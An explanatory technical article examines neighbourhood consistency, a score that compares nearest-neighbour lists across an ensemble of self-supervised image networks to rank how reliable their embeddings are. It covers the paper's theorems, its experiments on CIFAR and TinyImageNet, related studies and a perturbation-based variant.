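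However, a distance of 0.1 requires a cosine similarity of 0.995, because the squared Euclidean distance between vectors of length one is twice their cosine distance. Two photographs with a similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. With the same $L$ and $\sigma$, the theorem then allows a variance of 0.89, and the tighter version allows 0.47. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25 anyway, so neither bound is informative here. Theorem 2 is more useful as a reason to look for shared neighbours than as a way to calculate uncertainty.

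### From an anchor to a score

The bound has a more basic problem for a practitioner. Both $L$ and $\sigma$ depend on the downstream heads, and the point of the exercise is to do without them. Park and colleagues therefore don't try to find a good anchor. They measure how many candidates there are, on the reasoning that an input with many shared neighbours is more likely to have a reliable one among them. The resulting score is neighbourhood consistency (NC), and its calculation takes five steps:

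1. Draw a reference set from the data on which the models were trained.
2. Embed the reference set and the test input with each of the $M$ models.
3. In each model $i$, list the $k$ reference inputs nearest to the test input. Call this set $N_i$.
4. For each pair of models, compute the similarity of their two sets.
5. Combine the similarities of all the pairs.

The formula in the paper is

$$\text{NC}_k(x^*)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\text{Sim}(N_i,N_j)$$

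One choice for Sim is Jaccard similarity, the number of members two sets share divided by the number of distinct members in the two combined. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the fox photograph's neighbours in three models are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. The first two sets share a and b out of four distinct members, so their similarity is 0.5. Each of the other two pairs shares only a, out of five, so its similarity is 0.2. The mean over the three pairs is 0.3.

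The printed formula gives 0.1 instead, because it divides the total of 0.9 by nine rather than by three. Dividing by $M^2$ is right for a variance, which is where the factor comes from, but there are only $M(M-1)/2$ pairs to average. Even with identical neighbour sets the printed score can't exceed $(M-1)/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two models and 0.45 for ten. The mistake is harmless when ranking inputs with one ensemble, because every score shrinks by the same factor. It would matter to anyone comparing scores from ensembles of different sizes. (All the NC values below are means over pairs.)

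NC is correct in both examples where feature variance fails. It is 1 for the rotated pair of models, whose neighbour sets are identical, and 0 for the fox that lies among dogs in one model and cats in the other. NC also works for models whose embeddings have different lengths, and it requires only the models' outputs, not their weights.

Park and colleagues consider two other versions before settling on $k$-nearest neighbours. The first describes the test input by its distance to every reference input, which is one form of relative representation. They consider this too much information. The second keeps only the reference inputs within some fixed distance. This is closest to what Theorem 2 requires, but it isn't obvious what distance counts as small in a given space. Taking the nearest $k$ avoids having to choose a distance, but it also discards the distances themselves, on which the bound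 depends.

Theorem 2 also assumes a single anchor that is close to the test input in every model, whereas NC compares models in pairs. The same NC score can therefore occur whether or not all the models share a neighbour. NC is 0.2 for the sets {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {a, f, g}, which all contain a, and also for {a, b, c}, {a, d, e} and {b, d, f}, where every pair shares a member but no member is common to all three. However, the proof goes pair by pair, so it also works with a different anchor for each pair, provided that each anchor is close to the test input in both models and that the two heads agree about it.

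Choosing $k$ involves a trade-off. A larger $k$ yields more shared neighbours, but some may be far from the test input, which makes $\varepsilon$ large. A smaller $k$ keeps the neighbours close but leaves fewer candidates for the anchor. The bound holds for any anchor, so the best one can be used, but the best of a few candidates may not be very good. If $k$ is the size of the whole reference set, every input has the same neighbours in every model and scores 1. In the experiments, performance rises and then falls as $k$ grows, as expected.

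Two unrelated lists of 100 neighbours from a reference set of 5,000 images would share two images by chance on average, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.01. Lists of 1,000 would share 200, for a similarity of about 0.11. So with 100 neighbours, even a modest score indicates that the models have something in common.

### Neighbour overlap without a guarantee

Researchers compared neighbour lists before anyone had proved a theorem about them. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of retraining word embeddings on newer text. They trained embeddings on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, built the same kinds of predictor on each set of embeddings, and counted how many predictions changed. One measure they tested was the share of nearest neighbours that a word has in common between the two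 embeddings, averaged over 1,000 random words.

This overlap tracked the changed predictions well, but Leszczynski and colleagues note that it "lacks theoretical guarantees". They proposed another measure that has one. It finds the main patterns of variation in each embedding's table of dot products between all pairs of words, then measures how much these patterns differ between the two embeddings. Both sets of patterns use the words as coordinates, so rotating either embedding doesn't change the result. They proved a link between this measure and the expected disagreement between linear regression models built on the two embeddings.

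In the tests, neighbour overlap, which has no proof, did at least as well overall as the rival measure that does, and often slightly better. The rival's rank correlation with the changed predictions ranged from 0.09 below that of neighbour overlap to 0.04 above it. In picking the more stable of two settings, the rival made between 0.95 and 1.55 times as many errors as neighbour overlap.

Theorem 2 only partly fills this gap. It applies to a single test input, whereas the word-embedding measures give one number for a whole vocabulary. But it concerns an anchor with known properties, while NC counts possible anchors. The proof does not show that an input with 60 shared neighbours has less prediction variance than an input with 40. That is an assumption that has to be tested empirically, as it was for word embeddings.

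### Jaccard similarity or the overlap coefficient

The other option that Park and colleagues offer for Sim is the overlap coefficient, which divides the number of shared members by the size of the smaller set. When both sets have $k$ members and share $s$ of them,

$$\text{Jaccard}=\frac{s}{2k-s}\qquad\text{Overlap}=\frac{s}{k}$$

Both versions of the score increase with $s$, so with two models they rank test inputs in the same order. With three or more models the rankings can differ, because the score is then an average over pairs, and Jaccard similarity rises slowly when $s$ is small and steeply near full agreement. Park and colleagues conclude that the rankings are the same and the choice of version doesn't matter, but this is guaranteed only for two models.

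| Neighbour sets in three models | Jaccard, by pair | Mean | Overlap, by pair | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, e, f} | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 |
| {a, b, c}, {a, b, c}, {d, e, f} | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 |

Jaccard similarity ranks the second input above the first, while the overlap coefficient reverses that order. The overlap coefficient's ranking seems better here. The first input has a neighbour common to all three models, so Theorem 2 can apply to it. For the second input, one model disagrees completely with the other two, which an uncertainty score should detect. How often the two rankings differ for ten models and 100 neighbours has to be tested, but an experiment should at least state which measure it uses.

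### When the models share no neighbour

Theorem 2 says that a good anchor implies agreement. The extended version of the paper adds a converse, Theorem 3: if a test input has no consistent neighbour, it is either out-of-distribution or unreliable. Park and colleagues prove it by showing that an input which is neither must have a consistent neighbour. They assume the following:

- In at least one model, some reference input $x^r$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the test input.
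- Any two models' predictions for $x^r$ differ by at most $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$, and so do any two models' predictions for the test input.
- The heads are bi-Lipschitz. Moving an embedding by a distance $d$ changes the prediction by at most $Ld$, as before, but also by at least $md$, for some $m$ greater than zero.

In the first model, the predictions for the two inputs differ by at most $L\varepsilon$. Switching to another model changes each prediction by at most $\sigma_{\text{ref}}$, so there they differ by at most $L\varepsilon+2\sigma_{\text{ref}}$. The lower limit on the heads then turns a small difference in predictions into a small distance between embeddings. In every model, $x^r$ lies within

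$$\varepsilon'=\frac{L\varepsilon+2\sigma_{\text{ref}}}{m}$$

of the test input. With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\sigma_{\text{ref}}=0.05$ and $m=0.5$, this distance is 0.4. If $m$ is 0.1 it is 2, which is the diameter of the space when all embeddings have length one, so the conclusion would be true of any two inputs.

Linear heads do not in general satisfy the lower limit, although Park and colleagues state that they do. A head with weights (2, 1) gives a score of 0 to both the embedding (0, 0) and the embedding (1, −2). These points are 2.24 apart but have identical predictions, so no positive $m$ satisfies the limit. This happens whenever a linear head has fewer outputs than the embedding has coordinates, because some direction in the embedding then has no effect on any output. For a head that sorts 512-coordinate embeddings into ten classes, there are at least 502 independent directions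 like this. The heads in the paper's main experiments have only two classes.

The lower limit could still hold if the embeddings that occur in practice filled only a thin part of the space. With a single output, however, they would have to lie along something like a curve, which would make them of little use for other tasks. The limit might also hold if the heads for many tasks were joined into one long prediction, but this requires at least as many outputs as the embedding has coordinates. Ten classes yield only 45 two-class tasks, far fewer than the 512 needed.

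The theorem can fail for ordinary heads. Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding records whether an animal belongs to the dog family and the second records something irrelevant, such as the lighting. Model 1 puts the test fox and a reference fox both at (1, 0). Model 2 puts the test fox at (1, 0) and the reference fox at (1, 5). The best head in each model has weights (1, 0) and gives both foxes a score of 1. The test fox is reliable for this task and has a close, reliable neighbour in model 1. But the two foxes are far apart in model 2, so if the reference set contains no other fox, the test fox has no consistent neighbour.

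Without the lower limit, we can still prove that the two inputs get similar predictions in every model, but not that they get similar embeddings, which are all that NC uses.

The proof of Theorem 3 also uses "out-of-distribution" in an unusual sense, to mean that no reliable reference input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the test input in any model. An ordinary photograph from the training data would count as out-of-distribution if all its neighbours were unreliable. The theorem also doesn't determine which of its two alternatives applies.

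Even if all the assumptions held, a low NC score would not rule out a consistent neighbour, because the theorem is about distances and the score compares ranks. If a reference set has 5,000 images in ten equally large classes, and every model packs each class into a tight cluster, the test fox has 500 excellent anchors in every model. Trivial details may determine which 100 of them are nearest. If the choice were random, two lists would share about 20 images, giving a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11, although any head that separates the classes would treat all 500 alike. Low NC can thus reflect differences between models that no task depends on.

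*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, takes a similar view of such measures in general. It argues that comparisons of embeddings and comparisons of outputs should not be expected to correlate, but that a large difference in outputs should show up in some measure of the embeddings. Theorem 2 is consistent with the second claim. If the predictions for an input vary widely, no reliable reference input can be close to it in all the models. The reverse inference, from different neighbours to different predictions, lacks support.

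### Rotated and stretched spaces

NC can therefore give a false alarm when two models differ only in ways that don't affect what a head can predict. For example, suppose the first model places the test input at the origin and reference inputs a and b at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the nearest neighbour is a. The second model is identical except that its first axis is stretched threefold. This moves a to (3, 0) and makes b the nearest neighbour. With $k=1$, the two neighbour lists don't overlap and NC is 0, although a linear head can undo the stretch.

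Theorem 1 proves that feature variance can fail in the same way, but fewer changes can cause the failure in NC. According to the table of measures in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, reordering the coordinates, rotating the space or scaling it uniformly does not change the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours, but some other invertible linear maps do.

Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine similarities (*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, 2023). Suppose the test input is at (1, 0), a is at (10, 1) and b is at (1, 0.5). By cosine distance, a is nearer to the test input. Adding (0, 5) to everything moves the three points to (1, 5), (10, 6) and (1, 5.5), and now b is nearer. An NC score based on cosine distance can therefore change even though a head could cancel the shift with its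 bias term.

Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on which heads are allowed. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues, from intuition and from the way networks learn, that a similarity measure should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not every invertible linear map. The argument partly applies to heads too, since a penalty on large weights can keep a head from fully undoing a stretch. But representation reliability assumes the best possible heads. If these can include any linear head, the low score in the stretch example is wrong by that standard.

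How much this matters depends on how unevenly real models stretch their spaces relative to one another. The uneven stretching may be slight between models with the same design and training procedure. Nelson and colleagues give conditions under which the differences between such models are close to a rotation, though those conditions are hard to check. There is less reason to expect such small differences between models with different designs.

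One could remove the stretch before comparing neighbours by whitening each model's embeddings, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. If the two models' embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, whitening leaves at most a rotation or reflection between them, and their Euclidean neighbours then match exactly. The survey describes a measure of whole-space similarity that uses whitening. However, whitening also enlarges directions in which the embeddings barely vary, and some of those may be mostly noise. Another measure in the survey instead discards the least variable directions before comparing the embeddings.

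### Shared errors and unreliable anchors

NC can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a high score to an input that the models handle badly. Both theorems concern only agreement, so NC does not detect an error that all the models share. For example, if every model places a photograph of a fox among the same photographs of dogs, the neighbour lists are identical and NC is 1 despite the error.

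To see what a guarantee of accuracy would need, let $y^*$ be the correct answer for the test input and $y^r$ the correct answer for the anchor. The triangle inequality gives

$$|f_i(x^*)-y^*|\le L\varepsilon+|f_i(x^r)-y^r|+|y^r-y^*|$$

The first term is small when the anchor is close, and the second is small when the models are accurate on the anchor. The third is the difference between the two correct answers, which comparing embeddings cannot reveal. Suppose the task is to detect dogs, so the anchor's correct answer is 1 and the fox's is 0. If $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and every model predicts 0.95 for the anchor, then every model gives the fox a probability of at least 0.85 of being a dog. The anchor makes the models agree, but on the wrong answer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous link between uncertainty and accuracy is hard to establish, and they rely on the correlation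 between the two in experiments.

The anchor may also be unreliable. A badly blurred photograph could have other blurred photographs as its neighbours in every model. Its NC would be high, but the heads might disagree about the whole group. If $\sigma$ at the anchor is 0.4 rather than 0.05, the bound in Theorem 2 rises from 0.037 to 0.29, which is more than the greatest possible variance of a probability. NC is the same in both cases because the neighbour lists are the same. Raising $k$ helps only if the additional neighbours include some clear photographs.

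Drawing the reference set from the training data makes reliable anchors more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since models usually do better on inputs they have seen. A user could train heads for a few tasks and discard the reference inputs on which the heads disagree. That would require labelled data, which NC is meant to avoid needing, and a reference input that is reliable for those tasks may be unreliable for the next one.

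Distance poses the same problem as anchor quality, because every input has $k$ nearest neighbours, however far away they are. A pencil drawing given to models trained on photographs might be 1.2 away from its closest reference image in every space and still have the same 100 nearest neighbours in each. With $L=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, Theorem 2 would then allow a prediction variance of about 3, so the heads could disagree completely about the drawing even though its NC would be 1.

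## Experiments with separately trained ensembles

The theorems do not establish whether images with more shared neighbours have more reliable embeddings. Park and colleagues tested this on image networks small enough to train many times. For each setting, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They then gave every test image an NC score and three simpler scores, and checked how closely each score's ranking of the images matched a ranking by measured reliability.

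### The networks, the tasks and the scores

Besides SimCLR, the experiments cover two other ways of training without labels. Momentum Contrast (MoCo) is also contrastive, but compares each photograph with a stored queue of vectors from earlier batches. Bootstrap Your Own Latent (BYOL) trains a network to predict, from one copy of a photograph, the output that a slowly updated version of the same network gives for the other copy. It does not compare different photographs.

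Park and colleagues combined each method with two standard image networks, ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50, and with three collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 200-class TinyImageNet). They trained each of the 18 combinations with ten seeds, for a total of 180 networks.

To measure reliability, they froze the networks and trained linear heads to tell two classes apart, with one task for every pair of classes. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 give 45 tasks. An image counts only in the tasks that include its own class, so a photograph of a dog counts in nine, such as dog versus cat and dog versus ship. For each task, they averaged the ten probabilities produced by the ten networks and their heads, then computed the entropy or the Brier score from that average. The photograph's measured reliability is the negative of its average score over the nine tasks.

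NC used 100 neighbours from a reference set of 5,000 training images. Its three rivals were:

- the distance to the nearest reference image, where closer counts as more reliable
- the norm (length) of the embedding, where longer counts as more reliable
- feature variance, where lower counts as more reliable

The first two need only one network, so Park and colleagues averaged them over all ten. They repeated everything with five random reference sets, and the correlations varied by less than 0.01 on average. But they trained only one ensemble of ten for each setting, so this spread doesn't show how much the results would change with ten new networks.

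### Results on the training dataset

In the first tests, the heads were trained on the same dataset as the networks. The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and reliability for ResNet-18, with reliability measured by entropy.

| Training method and dataset | NC | Nearest distance | Norm | Feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 0.387 | 0.302 | 0.291 | −0.048 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 0.313 | 0.076 | 0.120 | −0.189 |
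| BYOL, CIFAR-10 | 0.275 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| BYOL, CIFAR-100 | 0.235 | −0.148 | 0.166 | −0.173 |
| MoCo, CIFAR-10 | 0.416 | 0.352 | 0.324 | 0.052 |
| MoCo, CIFAR-100 | 0.363 | 0.225 | 0.219 | −0.142 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.387 means NC ordered about 69% of image pairs correctly. In the same setting, nearest distance and norm each ordered about 65% correctly, and feature variance 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

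Someone using such a score would probably want to set aside the least reliable images. As a rough guide, if NC and reliability followed a joint normal distribution with this tau, the tenth of images with the lowest NC would contain a little over a third of the least reliable tenth, compared with a tenth for a random choice. The score would therefore help in deciding which images a person should check first, but it would miss most of the least reliable ones.

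NC had the highest correlation in 22 of the 24 comparisons on the training datasets (three training methods, two networks, two datasets and two measures of reliability). The two exceptions were both for MoCo with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, where NC ranked third. The correlations with entropy there were nearly equal, at 0.383 for nearest distance, 0.380 for norm and 0.376 for NC.

NC correlated less strongly with the Brier score than with entropy in all of these settings. For SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.387 with entropy and 0.326 with the Brier score. For BYOL with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it was 0.323 with entropy and 0.173 with the Brier score. Unlike entropy, the Brier score takes the correct answer into account, so NC ranked images better by the heads' confidence than by their accuracy.

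Neither measure is the prediction variance that the theorem about anchors bounds, so the experiments don't directly test the theorem's explanation. They do show that NC is useful for ranking images.

### Feature variance in practice

The proof about feature variance shows only that the score can fail. The score failed on CIFAR-100, where it correlated negatively with both measures of reliability for all six ensembles. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was slightly negative for SimCLR and weakly positive for BYOL and MoCo.

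Those figures come from embeddings rescaled to length one. Without rescaling, the correlation between feature variance and reliability was negative in all 24 comparisons, reaching as low as −0.37. It was often about as strong as the norm's correlation but opposite in sign. For BYOL with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, the correlation with entropy-based reliability was 0.199 for the norm and −0.200 for raw feature variance.

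A short calculation suggests why. If the $M$ embeddings of an input all have length $\ell$, and the average cosine between two of them is $c$, then

$$\text{FV}=\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)(1-c)\,\ell^2$$

When the networks' axes are unrelated, $c$ probably depends little on how well the networks handle the input. Most of the variation in feature variance then comes from $\ell^2$. Park and colleagues note that longer embeddings tend to be more reliable, so a score that treats high variance as a sign of unreliability ranks the images in roughly the reverse of the correct order.

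Reversing the raw score would only turn it into a version of the norm that takes more compute, because the norm needs no ensemble. Reversing the rescaled score would help on CIFAR-100 but hurt on CIFAR-10 with BYOL or MoCo, and without labels a user couldn't tell whether to reverse it.

### Transfer to other datasets

People often apply an embedding model to images unlike those it was trained on. To imitate this, Park and colleagues trained heads for the TinyImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another dataset with ten classes. The reference images still came from TinyImageNet.

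The correlations were weaker, and the norm became a serious competitor. Averaging the published values over all the ensembles in each group gives the following:

| Heads trained on | Reliability measure | NC | Nearest distance | Norm | Feature variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the networks' own dataset | entropy | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| the networks' own dataset | Brier | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.05 |
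| a new dataset | entropy | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.14 |
| a new dataset | Brier | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

An average tau of 0.12 means that NC ordered about 56% of pairs correctly by Brier score. Under the same normal approximation, the 10% of images with the lowest NC would contain only about a sixth of the least reliable 10%. The norm, which requires only one network, had an average tau of 0.09, which corresponds to about 54% of pairs.

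NC had the highest correlation in 23 of the 36 transfer comparisons and the norm in the other 13. The results depended on the dataset:

- On CIFAR-100, NC came first in all 12 comparisons.
- On CIFAR-10, the norm came first in eight of 12, including every comparison for SimCLR and MoCo. With SimCLR and ResNet-18, for example, it reached 0.212 with entropy and NC 0.173.
- On STL-10, the norm came first in five of 12. NC's weakest result with entropy was 0.037, for BYOL with ResNet-18, which is only about 52% of pairs in the right order.

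Park and colleagues suggest that the norm does well here because it is good at detecting images unlike the training data, whose representations are more likely to be unreliable. NC can't detect these images directly because it ignores how far away the neighbours are. A user could compute both scores, but the experiments don't include a combination.

### Confident heads and correct heads

The main experiments use only two-class tasks. An appendix repeats them with a single head that chooses among all the classes at once, using CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories instead of its 100 classes. The results changed little for SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where NC's correlation was 0.385 with entropy and 0.320 with the Brier score. For BYOL, the gap between confidence and accuracy became much wider.

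For ResNet-50 trained with BYOL on TinyImageNet, with a head trained on the 20 CIFAR-100 categories, NC's correlation was 0.412 with entropy-based reliability and 0.017 with Brier-based reliability. NC therefore put about 71% of image pairs in the right order by confidence and 51% by Brier score. The two results can differ because confident mistakes get the worst Brier scores. If enough confident predictions are wrong, ranking images by confidence no longer ranks them by accuracy.

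Park and colleagues conclude that NC's correlation with reliability, unlike that of the rival scores, is positive in all settings. This holds for all the two-class tasks, but the appendix contains two exceptions. For BYOL on STL-10 with the Brier score, the correlation is −0.003 with ResNet-18 and −0.023 with ResNet-50. The first is indistinguishable from zero. The second is also small, but it is about seven times the standard deviation across reference sets, so the choice of reference images doesn't explain it.

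For the ResNet-50 networks where NC had a correlation of −0.023 with the Brier score, its correlation with entropy, which measures the heads' confidence, was 0.268. Anyone who checked NC only against entropy would have concluded that it worked.

### Ensemble size, neighbours and distance

NC's correlation rose with the number of networks, but Park and colleagues found that NC generally beat the other scores even with two. This is perhaps their most useful follow-up test, since training two networks takes a fifth as much compute as training ten. Two networks give only one pair of neighbour lists to compare, so at $k=100$ the score can take at most 101 different values and many images will tie.

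Park and colleagues also tried ten values of $k$ from 1 to 1,000. The correlation was highest at around $k = 100$ across different training methods, networks and datasets. This consistency is useful because a user without labels can't tune $k$. The paper also gives this value as 2% of the reference set, but every run used 5,000 reference images, so we can't tell from these tests whether the number or the percentage matters. With a million reference images, keeping the number fixed would give 100 neighbours, while keeping the percentage fixed would give 20,000.

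The choice of distance affected NC much less than it affected nearest distance. The table shows how both scores changed for SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with reliability measured by entropy.

| Distance | NC | Nearest distance |
|---|---|---|
| cosine | 0.387 | 0.302 |
| Euclidean | 0.324 | −0.059 |

Using Euclidean distance usually lowered NC's correlation slightly on the training datasets, but raised it from 0.352 to 0.370 for BYOL with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The correlation stayed positive in all 60 two-class comparisons that used Euclidean distance. Much of this stability probably comes from NC's use of distance ranks. An embedding with a large norm lies far from most reference images, which inflates its distance to the nearest one even when the embedding is reliable. It still has 100 nearest neighbours, which can be checked against those from another network.

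Park and colleagues compare NC with feature variance on unaligned embeddings, but not with feature variance after an alignment step, such as rotating each network's embeddings to match another's on the reference set. They also report no results for the version that compares distances to every reference image. The experiments therefore show that some form of alignment helps, but not that neighbour lists are the best form.

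### Limits of the tasks and the score

Every task in these experiments involves classifying the object in a small photograph, and all the tasks for a dataset come from the same set of labels. A network that ignored colour could look reliable on all of them. Tasks about colour, position, texture or the number of objects would test the definition more thoroughly.

The networks are also small by current standards. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and ResNet-50 about 25 million, and the CIFAR photographs are 32 by 32 pixels. The method doesn't depend on this scale, but these experiments didn't test how well NC ranks inputs for large models trained on much broader data.

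NC isn't a probability either. A score of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of heads will be right, or that the embedding has a 30% chance of being good. The typical score depends on the number of neighbours, the size of the reference set and how similar the networks are to one another. Converting a score into an error rate requires labelled examples from the task, which NC was designed not to need. Without them, a user can rank images by NC but has no principled threshold for rejecting one.

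### Ten networks with the same blind spots

Park described the approach to MIT News as "like measuring the consensus" among models. The networks in these ensembles have the same architecture, training data and training method, so they can also share errors. For example, SimCLR's random colour distortions encourage every network to rely less on colour, so all ten could fail to distinguish red foxes from white ones and still have matching neighbour lists.

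Self-supervised networks may be especially prone to this kind of agreement. *Identifiability and recoverability in self-supervised models* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues) describes the stability of these networks' internal representations as surprising. An ensemble of networks trained from different seeds reveals less about errors that come from the data or the method as the training runs become more alike.

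Park and colleagues don't report how often images with high NC were misclassified by every network, which would measure the problem directly. *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It examines heads that mark regions in medical images, built on a pool of frozen embedding models, and measures how much the wrongly marked pixels overlap for each pair of heads. Pairs whose embedding models came from the same bundle or release shared more errors than other pairs, both pixels marked by mistake and pixels missed. Networks that differ only in their seed are even more closely related, so they may well share even more errors, but the study doesn't test them.

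Using less closely related models may not be enough. *CANDOR* (2026) identifies the images with discordant neighbourhoods under each of a range of medical embedding models. For chest X-rays, these sets of images overlapped more than expected by chance in 655 of 660 comparisons between two models, and the excess was statistically significant in 606 after correction for multiple tests. For dermatology, eye, tissue and breast images, the excess was significant in all 268 comparisons.

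*CANDOR* lists several possible causes of the overlap: wrong labels, cases that are hard for any model, related architectures and common preprocessing. A more varied ensemble could avoid only the last two. For photographs of birds and aircraft, however, the overlap exceeded chance in only about half of the comparisons, roughly what one would expect if the models' discordant images were unrelated.

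### The cost of retraining

The extended paper calls its methods training-free because they need no training beyond that of the embedding models. But someone who has downloaded a single model would have to train at least one more from scratch to form an ensemble. Park and colleagues could train 180 networks because each was small enough for a single graphics processor. Few users of a large commercial model could repeat its training, and many don't have access to its training data.

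Each new input requires a smaller amount of computation, because it has to pass through all the networks before the neighbour search. The search takes little computation with 5,000 reference images, but more as the reference set grows. A model's developer has an advantage because it may already have several training runs left over from development. It is unclear whether those would work as well as ten planned seeds, because development runs usually differ in more than the seed.

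### Agreement between models of different kinds

No independent replication of the seed-ensemble experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest test avoids retraining by using existing models that different groups trained in different ways. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three image models: CLIP, trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, trained on images alone; and a vision transformer trained on labelled images.

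Their score is closely related to NC. It takes the 50 nearest neighbours of an image in CLIP's representation space, finds what share of them are also among the 50 nearest in each of the other two models, and averages the two shares. Unlike NC, it doesn't compare the other two models with each other. The reference set was the full ImageNet training set of about 1.28 million images, so 50 neighbours were 0.004% of it, far below the 2% that worked best in the seed experiments.

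Ma and colleagues trained a linear head on CLIP's embeddings for each of nine datasets, covering subjects such as aircraft, food, pets and satellite images. They measured the correlation between disagreement and the head's Brier score using a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties, where a positive value means more disagreement goes with larger errors. The correlation was positive on all nine datasets but averaged only 0.18, ranging from 0.09 for cars and satellite images to 0.32 for food.

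This is between NC's averages with the Brier score on its own training datasets (0.26) and on new ones (0.12). The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Ma and colleagues evaluated one model's head rather than the average of an ensemble, and used many classes at once rather than two. Still, a different research group, using larger models and a different reference set, also found that shared neighbours carried some information about accuracy.

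In a separate test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the heads on all three models were correct for 24.1% of photographs with an agreement score below 0.10 and 68.3% of those with a score of at least 0.40. At least one head was still wrong on almost a third of the photographs in the high-agreement group.

The study doesn't show whether NC is better than simpler scores, because its comparison with errors leaves out nearest distance and the norm. Feature variance couldn't be computed across these models, since CLIP's embeddings have 512 coordinates and the others have 768. Low agreement is also harder to interpret than in a seed ensemble. Two models trained for different purposes may place an image among different neighbours because each captures useful information that the other doesn't.

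*To Align or Not To Align* (2026) uses the same kind of neighbour overlap to compare pairs of models before they are trained to work together. Across its models, overlap averaged over a dataset was more closely related to performance on new tasks than a measure of whole-space similarity was. This supports the general idea of comparing local neighbourhoods, but it doesn't test whether low overlap for one image predicts errors on that image.

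Ma and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the agreement score from one model's embedding alone, which avoids running several models on every new input. On ImageNet, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement (Pearson's $r$, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation) was between 0.71 and 0.75, depending on which model supplied the embedding. The predicted scores correlated slightly better with CLIP's errors than the measured scores did, with an average tau of 0.21 rather than 0.18. They suggest this may be because training filters out some of the noise in the measurements.

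CLIP's embedding also predicted agreement among three other models, though less accurately ($r=0.58$). Disagreement therefore depends partly on the image, and some images seem likely to cause disagreement among many kinds of models. The shortcut worked less well on unfamiliar inputs. The correlation between predicted and measured agreement fell from 0.73 at the lightest of five levels of added noise to 0.39 at the heaviest.

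## Experiments with perturbed copies of one model

NC needs at least two trained networks, but most people who use an embedding model have only one. In 2024 MIT News reported that Park and colleagues wanted a more efficient way to build an ensemble, perhaps from small perturbations of a single model. Marco Pavone, a Stanford researcher not involved in the work, hoped for extensions that could "operate without requiring model-ensembling". The extended paper proposes such an extension, perturbation-based neighbourhood consistency (PNC), which compares neighbour lists across copies of one network that differ only by random noise in their weights.

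### From one network to ten copies

PNC takes three steps:

1. For every weight in the network, draw a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{pert}}$.
2. Add these numbers to the trained weights to get a perturbed copy. Repeat with fresh noise until there are about ten copies.
3. Compute NC across the copies, as for separately trained networks.

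PNC requires no training, but the user needs access to the model's weights. Unlike NC, it therefore doesn't work for a commercial model that returns only embeddings.

Park and colleagues justify PNC with the older idea that networks tend to do better on new data if they sit at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect the outputs. PNC extends this idea from comparing whole networks to comparing inputs within one network.

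Inputs get clearly different scores only at intermediate noise levels, where some keep their neighbours and others lose them. With very little noise, the copies are nearly identical and every input scores close to 1. A lot of noise destroys the structure of the embeddings, so the neighbour lists become close to random and every score drops towards 0.

Park and colleagues choose the level at which the scores of the reference images vary most, a procedure they call PNC-spread tuning. Suppose four reference photographs get these scores at three noise levels:

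| Noise | Scores of the four photographs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.007 |
| medium | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.27 |
| high | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.004 |

The procedure picks the medium level without using labels. Park and colleagues considered 21 candidate levels from 0.00001 to 1, each about 1.8 times the one before. They left out the highest levels, at which some networks produced numbers too large for the computer to store. With ten copies per level and 5,000 reference images, tuning takes about a million passes through the network, which is far less computation than training another one.

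A wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee that they track reliability, because even slight noise can reshuffle an image's nearest neighbours in a tight cluster, where any of them would make a good anchor. The noise level with the widest spread therefore has to be tested to see whether it also works well for ranking images.

### An anchor that is usually close

Theorem 4 adapts the earlier bound to noisy copies. The original, Theorem 2, requires an anchor within $\varepsilon$ of the test input in every model. Random noise makes this hard to guarantee, since an occasional draw may throw the two far apart. Theorem 4 instead limits an average over the distribution $\mathcal{P}$ from which the weights $\theta$ come:

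$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[\|h(x^*;\theta)-h(x^r;\theta)\|^4\big]\le\varepsilon^4$$

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the predictions for the anchor, and let $L=\mathbb{E}[L_\theta^4]^{1/4}$, where $L_\theta$ is the Lipschitz constant of the best head for the copy with weights $\theta$. The variance of the predictions for the test input is then at most $(\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon+\sigma)^2$, the same expression as before.

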